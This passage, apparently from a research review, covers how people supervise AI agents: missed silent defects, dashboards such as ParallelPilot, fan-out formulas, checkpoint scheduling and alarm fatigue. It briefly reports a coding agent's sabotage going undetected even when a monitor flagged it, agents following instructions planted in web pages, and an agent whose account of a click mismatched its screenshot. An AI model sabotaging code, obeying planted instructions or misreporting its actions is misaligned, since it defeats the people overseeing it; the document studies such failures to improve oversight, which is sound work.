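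Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and had missed manipulative claims about other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. "I did not even see other ones," said another. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, people answered no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. That difference is small, and it may be partly because supervisors watched a recording and couldn't scroll or explore the site themselves.

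This narrowing is a particular problem when the agent causes harm by leaving something unchanged. If a data-sharing box is already ticked, the agent shares the user's data by doing nothing, and a supervisor who watches only its clicks sees no sign of this. The display made supervision harder by putting the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as they did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for judging the website. Tang and colleagues suggest placing the agent's reasons and warnings directly on the page, but they haven't tested this.

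### How people supervise at work

Participants in these experiments had nothing else to do. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they oversee agents at work and let them choose more than one answer.

| Approach | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
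| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

At least ten people must have said both that they interrupt the agent and that they let it run with little monitoring. Both can be true if they watch some jobs and not others. 70.1% said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they pay less once the agent has proved reliable. This is reasonable, but it won't catch a serious mistake in a job that looked routine.

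Many agents display a running account of their reasoning, but 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip it or read less of it because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived. Of the full survey sample, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Although some people skip the reasoning, 57.9% asked for a lasting record or audit log that they could consult later.

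Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most preferred to agree on a plan, assign small tasks and review the results. One developer found that redirecting an agent partway through a task didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. When correcting an agent takes as much work as restarting it, developers have little reason to watch it unless it might do something that can't be undone.

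Behaviour logs match these accounts. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, recorded 16 people while an agent built web apps or generated videos. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute. With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs, where they answered messages, shopped or read lunch menus. They also had to keep checking back because the agent might finish or need help at any moment.

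### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make failures visible, since people who overlooked silent defects easily noticed a failed check. Seeing a blatant defect may also make people more alert to silent ones, but the effect may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a blatant one (39% and 40%).

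When an interface signals failures, people also find the absence of a signal reassuring. One participant accepted the code because the tests and the compulsory check had both passed, much as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display gave people false confidence. An interface could counter this by listing the requirements that no check has covered. That would direct people to the specific tests that most participants failed to run, though nobody in the study tried it.

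Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient they would replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used a forcing design, such as one that made them wait for the suggestion.

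| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost through bad advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people also used good advice slightly less. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them.

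The evidence is weaker for tasks closer to an agent's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a step changed, and the rest got no questions. People asked about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the group asked about assumptions was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the prompt with which people accepted flawed work more often.

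A well-timed warning may work better than a demand for reflection. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people talk to chatbots that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. When a separate model warned them as soon as it detected manipulation, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged any manipulation themselves. The warnings changed what people did but, as with the early exits in the dark-patterns study, that doesn't show that people understood the trick. The warnings also depend on the detector recognising the manipulation.

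Pu and colleagues instead gave people something useful to do while they waited. Their side panel, Sidecar, lists decisions the agent has made and answers questions about the job without changing the agent's work. With it, participants left the agent's tab during only 7 of 63 waits, and some discovered choices they had forgotten to specify. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many also paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code, so they might still miss an error that the panel didn't show. The study measured engagement but didn't test whether people caught more errors.

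Checking an AI's work is a separate task, so extra effort is hard to avoid. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, regardless of their experience or the size of the program. Like the operators in the study Bainbridge cited, they had to both do the task and check the computer.

Feedback may improve checking without interrupting every job. In the coding experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw their first results and 51% afterwards, although practice could explain some of the gain. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Operators seldom get such feedback at work, because a silent error may surface months later or never. Organisations can supply it by planting known errors as tests, which is relevant to the oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

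## One operator and many agents: the ParallelPilot dashboard

While a coding agent works, its operator often has nothing to do, and many developers use the time to start another agent. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who do this regularly, then built a dashboard to help. All 14 came from the researchers' own organisation at Microsoft and half were PhD interns, so their habits are those of early adopters.

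In June 2026, the 14 participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several agent sessions in parallel, 49% running one at a time and 6% working without AI. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. The most they had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could hand small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The usual reason for running sessions in parallel was impatience, and one participant said, "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen."

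They could not follow everything these sessions produced. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single request to Claude. Reading that output would take more than 13 minutes at an average speed of 238 words a minute.

Ten of the 14 developers arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, and some watched for a spinning icon to stop. They still came back to sessions that had been waiting for an answer. Errors and questions needed the quickest response, but people missed these signals most often. One developer returned to a window and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do there. Another found that when two agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the jobs one after the other.

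### Five practices and three tools

Long and colleagues sorted the developers' ways of coping into five practices, which they call PILOT:

1. Planning: divide the work into manageable tasks and prepare the instructions and files each agent needs.
2. Isolating: keep agents from changing the same code.
3. Logging: keep a written record of what each agent was told, tried and decided.
4. Observing: bring the state of every agent into one view.
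5. Triaging: decide which agent needs attention first.

The paper's software, ParallelPilot, runs beside a developer's ordinary coding tools. A planning screen covers the first two practices, a logger covers the third, and a dashboard covers the last two. The paper shows how the three parts fit together using an imaginary developer, Amelia, who has five tickets (requests for a fix or a new feature).

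Amelia pastes the tickets into the planning screen and attaches the code. An AI model finds that two of the tickets, one to fix how a list splits into pages and one to add a file export, would change the same file, and recommends doing them one after the other. It also finds that one ticket is for testing behaviour that another ticket has yet to define. The screen shows these links as a graph, along with a proposed timeline for three agents. Amelia asks whether a fourth agent would speed things up, learns that the work would still take two rounds, and keeps three.

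Work starts on three tickets at once: the page fix, a better display for empty lists, and a change to how a data-import tool retries after a failure. Each agent works in its own copy of the code. The logger saves everything the agents do. A model condenses this record into a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary for the dashboard.

The dashboard has a card for each ticket, in columns for work that is done, running or next. All three running cards are blue at first. About a minute later, the import card turns yellow and blinks, because the agent needs a decision on whether to abandon the import or skip the record when its retries run out. Amelia clicks through to that agent's terminal and answers. The card for the empty lists then turns green, which means only that the agent has reported finishing. Amelia inspects the changes and confirms them before the card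 moves to "Done". When the page fix is also finished and checked, she gives the file export to the same agent.

A model searches the logs for questions, errors, long inactivity and reports of completion to determine when a card should change colour. It flags the agents that need attention but doesn't rank them, so if two cards are blinking, Amelia has to choose which to deal with first. She also has to be watching the screen to notice them, unless a notification or a spoken status report reaches her elsewhere.

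### More tickets, but no more control

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at their company, 15 of whom had little or moderate experience of running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on a small dating app and a small shopping app, with six tickets and 20 minutes for each. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot for the other, and the researchers varied the order and which tool went with which app. With Copilot alone, the developers could still open several sessions, ask for a plan and keep notes.

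| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Keeping track took a lot of mental effort" (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| "I noticed when an agent finished, stalled, or needed my input" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
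| "I felt in control of what the agents were doing" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| "When I intervened, it successfully redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| "I trusted the output" (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. The differences in the last three rows weren't statistically significant, although a study this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

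The 63% measures how quickly agents produced code changes, whether or not the code worked. The researchers checked that each completed ticket had a matching code change, but participants didn't have to review or merge the changes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers missed most of the silent defects in code that had passed its automatic check. If the same happened here, some of the extra completed tickets would later need bug fixes.

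It is also unclear how much the dashboard contributed. The developers whose ratings for planning and coordination rose most with ParallelPilot also tended to have the largest gains in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Higher ratings for monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with output. These correlations come from only 16 people and can't establish a cause, but they fit what developers reported. Of the eight who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they went back to Copilot alone, for example by asking which tickets would change the same files. That probably made the measured difference smaller, and it suggests that some of the benefit comes from advice developers can follow without a dashboard. Still, participants rated the dashboard the most useful part of ParallelPilot, at 6.88 out of 7.

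### Knowing an agent's status and judging its work

ParallelPilot signals the operator when an agent stops, hits an error or reports that it has finished. An agent that is building the wrong thing triggers none of these signals, so its card stays blue. The dashboard helps operators perceive what is happening, but they need fuller situation awareness to recognize a mistaken approach and work out how to correct it.

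The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich described this problem two decades ago in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They give the example of a robot that is quickly closing the distance to its target but heading into a dead end. Measured by its current progress, it is doing well. People in their experiments often spotted such mistakes before the robot did, but they could see where the robot was going, while a developer can't tell from a card that reads "running" what direction an agent is taking the code.

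A summary can also weaken an operator's knowledge of the work. Two of the 16 developers said that checking each session by hand had helped them, because each switch made them reconstruct what the agent was doing. They did this less with ParallelPilot. One described "giving up my internal representation". Another, who preferred Copilot alone, admitted to "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot. A third tended to keep the work moving and was less likely to ask agents follow-up questions. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, except that here the automation had taken over part of the supervision as well as the coding.

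When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone. Even an explicit warning may not stop developers from accepting bad code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% still accepted malicious code when a monitor had flagged it.

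They recommend a short path from each status to the code, decisions and test results behind it. They also suggest varying the level of detail by task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a typo fix. The study didn't test whether either measure helps people catch mistakes.

### Fan-out: how many agents one person can manage

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. The standard formula uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore performance to that level.

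fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. After helping one agent, the operator has 12 minutes to help four others before the first needs attention again.

That schedule works only if the operator attends to every agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

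fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 2 minutes, the result drops to 12/(3 + 2) + 1 = 3.4, which in practice means three agents. An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that this one needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four military drones. Failing to notice caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, where the total also included the time operators spent working out what to do. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four interfaces people used. Only three people used each interface, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

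One of the interfaces distracted operators from drones that already needed help, a risk for dashboard designers to consider. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked current problems. Another interface let the computer arm and fire the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This gave operators less to do, but failures to notice still contributed to a 36% reduction in predicted fan-out.

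ParallelPilot probably reduces this kind of waiting, given how much better its users thought they were at noticing. If it cut the wait in the example from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, fan-out would rise from 3.4 to 4.4. Careful review would lower fan-out by more than that. If the operator spent 13.4 minutes reading all 3,200 words of an agent's output, fan-out would be 1.9, even with no waiting.

Running more agents doesn't necessarily get more done, either. Suppose each job needs one 3-minute check. An operator with five agents that take 12 minutes per job can finish 20 jobs an hour. If the agents become twice as fast, fan-out falls to 6/3 + 1 = 3, but the operator still finishes 20 jobs an hour because each job still takes 3 minutes to check. Once an operator is fully occupied, the only way to finish more jobs is to spend less time on each. A better display can help by saving the operator from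 searching through logs, but the operator also has an incentive to check less.

### Where the robot formula breaks down

Cummings and Mitchell assumed identical vehicles with independent tasks, but coding agents do different jobs that often depend on one another. Even when each agent works in its own copy of the code, somebody has to combine the results, and changes that work separately may fail together. The formula does not include the time needed to combine the results and deal with such failures.

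It also treats neglect time and interaction time as independent, though Olsen and Goodrich had warned that they aren't. With code, an agent that works alone for longer usually leaves more to review. If an agent that runs for 24 minutes needs 6 minutes of review, fan-out is 24/6 + 1 = 5, the same as before. Greater autonomy lets a person manage more agents only if review time grows more slowly than the time agents work alone.

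Neglect time is hard to define for an agent whose mistakes don't show. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use "activity time" to mean how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. An operator may not be able to safely ignore the robot for that long. A coding agent might misunderstand the task in its first minute and then run for an hour without asking a question.

In one respect, though, coding agents are easier to manage than drones. A drone may fly into danger while it waits for its operator, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually just loses time, which one of the interviewed developers called "wasting my agent's time".

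Measured limits vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users gained little from more than about eight simulated robots in a search task. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose the size of a drone fleet for an experiment. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 5 to 51 seconds at a time, which implies a fleet of roughly ten.

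Researchers also disagree about what the formula predicts. Cummings and Mitchell treat their version as an upper limit, but in the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The robots also surveyed an area much faster when a scheduling rule decided which robot the operator helped next than when the operator took requests in order of arrival. ParallelPilot, which leaves the order of requests to the developer, might benefit from a similar rule. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model in *Fan-Out Revisited* that they report is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

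For coding agents, the formula is better at showing what limits an operator than at giving a number. The available figures are modest. Most of the interviewed developers ran three sessions, and Long and colleagues cite a case study in which one developer with four agents finished projects in half the time it took to work on one task after another, only doubling the output.

### Multi-agent views in commercial products

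The main coding products now have similar screens. GitHub introduced one for its Copilot agent in *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex, which *Introducing the Codex app* calls "a command center for agents". In May, Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* announced a list of sessions to replace multiple terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger". Microsoft's VS Code editor also has an Agents window.

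| Product | How the operator learns that a session needs attention | How the operator steps in |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Opens a session from a list to see its live log | Types an instruction, which takes effect after the current tool call, or stops the session |
| Codex app | Gets a notification when a task finishes or needs approval, by default only while the app is in the background | Replies in the session or comments on the changed code |
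| Claude Code agent view | Sees sessions grouped by state, with those that need input near the top | Replies in a preview panel or opens the full session |
| VS Code Agents window | Checks a status list or uses an inbox view | Opens the session to answer, correct or review |

Claude Code's agent view comes closest to the ParallelPilot dashboard. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that each session has one row, with a coloured icon and a one-line summary. A small model writes the summary at the end of each turn. Between summaries, the row shows text from the session's recent output, so while an agent is working, the operator mostly sees what the agent reports about itself. There can also be more agents at work than rows, because the helper agents that a session starts don't get their own rows.

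A preview panel shows a session's latest output or the question it is waiting on, and how long it has waited. Anthropic says operators can rely on this panel most of the time without opening the full transcript, which may be true for questions such as which of two features to build. Permission requests also appear in the panel as text descriptions, and the operator can answer them by typing a reply. Someone working through a list of waiting sessions could therefore approve a command without looking at the work that led up to it.

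The products also differ in what counts as "done". In agent view, a green icon means that the task "finished successfully". ParallelPilot's green card prompts the developer to check the result first, and Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* warns that a completed response isn't proof that the task is correct. It tells developers to run the project's tests, and to run them again after combining work from several sessions. The window's "Commit" button, which records the changes, skips any automatic checks the project normally runs at that point, so developers who rely on them have to run them separately.

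Codex, Claude Code and VS Code all support worktrees, which are separate working copies of the same project. Worktrees protect files from conflicting edits by different agents, but Microsoft points out that they don't limit an agent's access to the rest of the computer or to outside services. GitHub's agent works in its own temporary environment. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, every change the agent records links to the session log, so a reviewer can trace why the agent made it.

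The vendors' guides mostly leave planning to the developer. Anthropic recommends agent view for independent tasks, and OpenAI's *Codex app features* suggests worktrees for them. Microsoft advises finishing a task before starting any that depend on it. None of the guides describes an equivalent of ParallelPilot's graph, which showed before either agent started that two of Amelia's tickets would change the same file.

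## Notifications: when the agent should call the operator

A dashboard helps only while the operator is looking at it. The rest of the time, the agent or the software around it has to decide when to send a notification. Every notification takes the operator away from something else, and people who get many unimportant ones learn to ignore them. But if an agent rarely calls anyone, a small early error can spoil much of the work that follows.

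### Horvitz's rule

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed a way to make this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, offer to help or go ahead. Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

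The rule also works for an agent in the middle of a job. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent finds a payment that is £12 less than the invoice, and it thinks the difference is a bank fee. A wrong entry would take 30 minutes to find and undo. A question would take 2 minutes of the bookkeeper's time. If the difference is a fee and the agent leaves it unrecorded, someone will need 10 minutes to sort it out later. If p is the probability that it is a fee, the expected costs in minutes are:

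- record the fee without asking: 30 × (1 − p)
- ask: 2
- leave it unrecorded: 10 × p

At p = 80%, these come to 6 minutes for recording the fee, 2 for asking and 8 for leaving it alone, so the agent should ask. It should record the fee without asking if p is above about 93%, and leave it alone if p is below 20%.

Whether the agent should ask depends on how much time the interruption takes. If the bookkeeper is busy and a question takes 6 minutes of their time, asking is worthwhile only when p is between 60% and 80%. Above 7.5 minutes, asking is never the best option. Real interruptions can take that long. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 office workers and found that the workers spent nearly 10 minutes on the switch caused by an alert, then another 10 to 15 minutes before returning to focused work. Some of that time went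 to other useful things, so not all of it was lost.

The damage an error would do matters even more. If the agent is about to email a file that might contain salaries, and a leak would be as bad as losing 50 hours of work, it should ask the operator first unless it is more than 99.9% sure the file is safe to send.

LookOut also waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading an email, estimating the reading time from the email's length.

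### Where to put checks in a long job

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. In a job with many steps, a check also affects how much work an error can spoil. Zhou, Roy and colleagues extended the idea to a whole sequence of steps in *When Should Users Check?* (2026).

They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A common error was a mismatch between the agent's account and its action: the activity list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. People dealt with errors in a regular cycle:

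1. **Confirm:** look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The model uses this cycle to estimate how long the rest of a job will take if the next check comes after a particular step. With the notation slightly condensed, the formula is

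T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + x(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | The last step the person has verified, and the step after which the next check comes |
| T(i, j) | Expected time from step i to the end of the job, given a next check at j |
| c(j) | Time to confirm the result at step j |
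| P(i, j) | Probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, found by multiplying their individual probabilities |
| F(i, m) | Probability that step m is the first wrong one: every step between i and m is right, and m is wrong |
| D(i, m) | Time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one |
| x(m) | Time to tell the agent how to correct step m |
| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(k) | Expected time from step k to the end if all later checks come at the best places; zero after the last step |

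The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case where everything is right and the job continues. The third covers each possible location of the first error, including the time to find it, fix it and continue from the last good step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the job and, for each i, picks the j that gives the lowest T.

The table gives the expected time for three schedules in a four-step job where confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. It leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt and for explaining corrections, since neither affects the choice of schedule.

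| Checks after | Each step right 80% of the time | Each step right 95% of the time | 80%, and each check costs an extra 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 75 s | 47 s | 325 s |
| Steps 2 and 4 | **67 s** | 30 s | 217 s |
| Step 4 only | 80 s | **25 s** | **180 s** |

One check halfway through is worthwhile only for the less reliable agent, and not if the operator needs 50 seconds to return from other work each time.

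Zhou and colleagues assume that results are clearly right or wrong, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps when looking for an error. They also assume that an error spoils the steps that follow, and that once the user has verified a step, everything before it counts as correct.

The model also assumes that a person who checks will notice an error, but the experiments on silent defects make this doubtful. Even in the small first study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A missed error is especially harmful here because the system marks the earlier steps as correct and starts the next search after the real mistake.

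### The 48-person test

The researchers then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
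| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

With intermediate checks, average time per task fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Most of the gain came from tasks with an early error, which people finished about 29% faster. With an error in the middle they saved about 2%, and with a late one they took 4.5% longer. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But participants had no other work to do during the study, so the results are weak evidence of how the checks would affect someone who has to leave a meeting to answer.

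The 13.54% saving was also measured only on tasks that contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of tasks would contain none, and extra checks on those would only add time, so the average saving in use would be smaller.

Agents have become more reliable since the researchers chose these rates, and the model's recommended number of checks falls as reliability rises. For a 16-step image-editing job, the recommended schedule is a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, when each step succeeds 99% of the time. Saving time is therefore no longer a reason to interrupt the operator during short jobs with reliable agents.

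Preventing harm is a reason to call the operator, but the model by Zhou and colleagues only minimises time. It treats a wrong item in a shopping cart and an email to the wrong person alike, as errors that only take time to redo. It also places checks after a step, which is too late to stop an email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the model account for money and risk as well as time, and that high-stakes actions always require a check, however accurate the agent is.

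### When the agent asks and when people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool still asked for approval by default.

New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

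Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company notes that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions presumably also trusted the tool more to begin with. And a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments.

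Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
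| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at almost a third of cases, was to give it information or corrections that it hadn't stopped to ask for. It probably should have asked for some of these. Claude classified the reasons itself by reading the sessions, so the shares are approximate.

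An agent can ask a useful question only if it recognises that it might be wrong. In the bank-fee example, an agent that is 95% sure will record the fee without notifying the bookkeeper, because the expected time lost to a mistake is 1.5 minutes and asking takes 2. If agents that sure are right only 80% of the time, the true expected loss is 6 minutes, three times as long as asking takes.

Developers can, to some extent, train agents to judge when to call the operator. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude also has to learn which gaps it can fill by looking something up and which depend on the user's preferences, so that only the user can fill them. Anthropic says Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

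Training won't cover every case, because an agent that has misread an instruction, or is following one that an attacker planted in a web page, may have no doubts. A fixed rule or an automatic reviewer therefore has to trigger the request for approval when an action could do serious harm. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its developer interface as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls in a job would still average two irreversible ones.

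### Lessons from alarms

Control rooms and hospitals have decades of experience with systems that interrupt people too often. In the process industries, the usual guidance comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British trade body, and the American standard ISA-18.2. In steady operation, about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes is acceptable, and about two every 10 minutes is the most a person can manage. More than 10 in 10 minutes is an alarm flood, in which operators start to miss things.

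Plants have gone far beyond that. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Hospitals have a chronic version of the problem. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Experts reviewed 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

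Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to alarms when the previous two hours had included many that needed no action. Responding slowly is reasonable when so few alarms matter, but it is dangerous for a patient who does need help.

Hospitals can remove many alarms without obvious harm. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart ward at Boston Medical Center that changed its default alarm limits, silenced alarms that nurses didn't need to act on, and upgraded the important ones so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, and the staff found no patient harmed by a missed event. The study compared only one ward before and after the change, so it was too small to rule out rare but serious harm.

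The ward followed a principle, also standard in process control, that an alarm should mean somebody has to do something. Many agent notifications don't follow it. "Task finished" usually needs no response for hours, while a question that has stopped the job needs one sooner. If both make the same sound, the operator learns to treat them alike. ERPNet Operator's *Notifications* describes a business tool that alerts users when an agent finishes, fails or needs confirmation, but sends nothing about a run of a few seconds that the user is already watching.

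The alarm limits can also help check whether one operator has too many agents. Five agents that each need help about every 12 minutes would send about 25 requests an hour, while the guidance for control rooms allows 6 to 12. The comparison is loose for someone whose whole job is answering agents, since plant operators have other duties, but it is closer for someone who runs agents alongside other work.

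### OpenAI's dots

Personal agents that work all day raise a further difficulty because they also contact the user about jobs nobody gave them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and connects to the user's apps. By December, dots were available on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan.

Between conversations, a dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that the dot has only read-only tools during this research, so it can't change anything in those apps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work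 for* (Reynar, 2026) describes an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he agreed.

In both examples the dot reads first, then sends the user a proposal that needs only a yes or no. If it guesses wrong about what the user wants, the user gets one unnecessary message. Much as in the situation Horvitz began with, the agent has to infer the goal as well as the method. The message also matters more, because someone who started a job has some idea of what to expect, but someone who receives an unexpected refund proposal has only the dot's account of the purchase and the policy.

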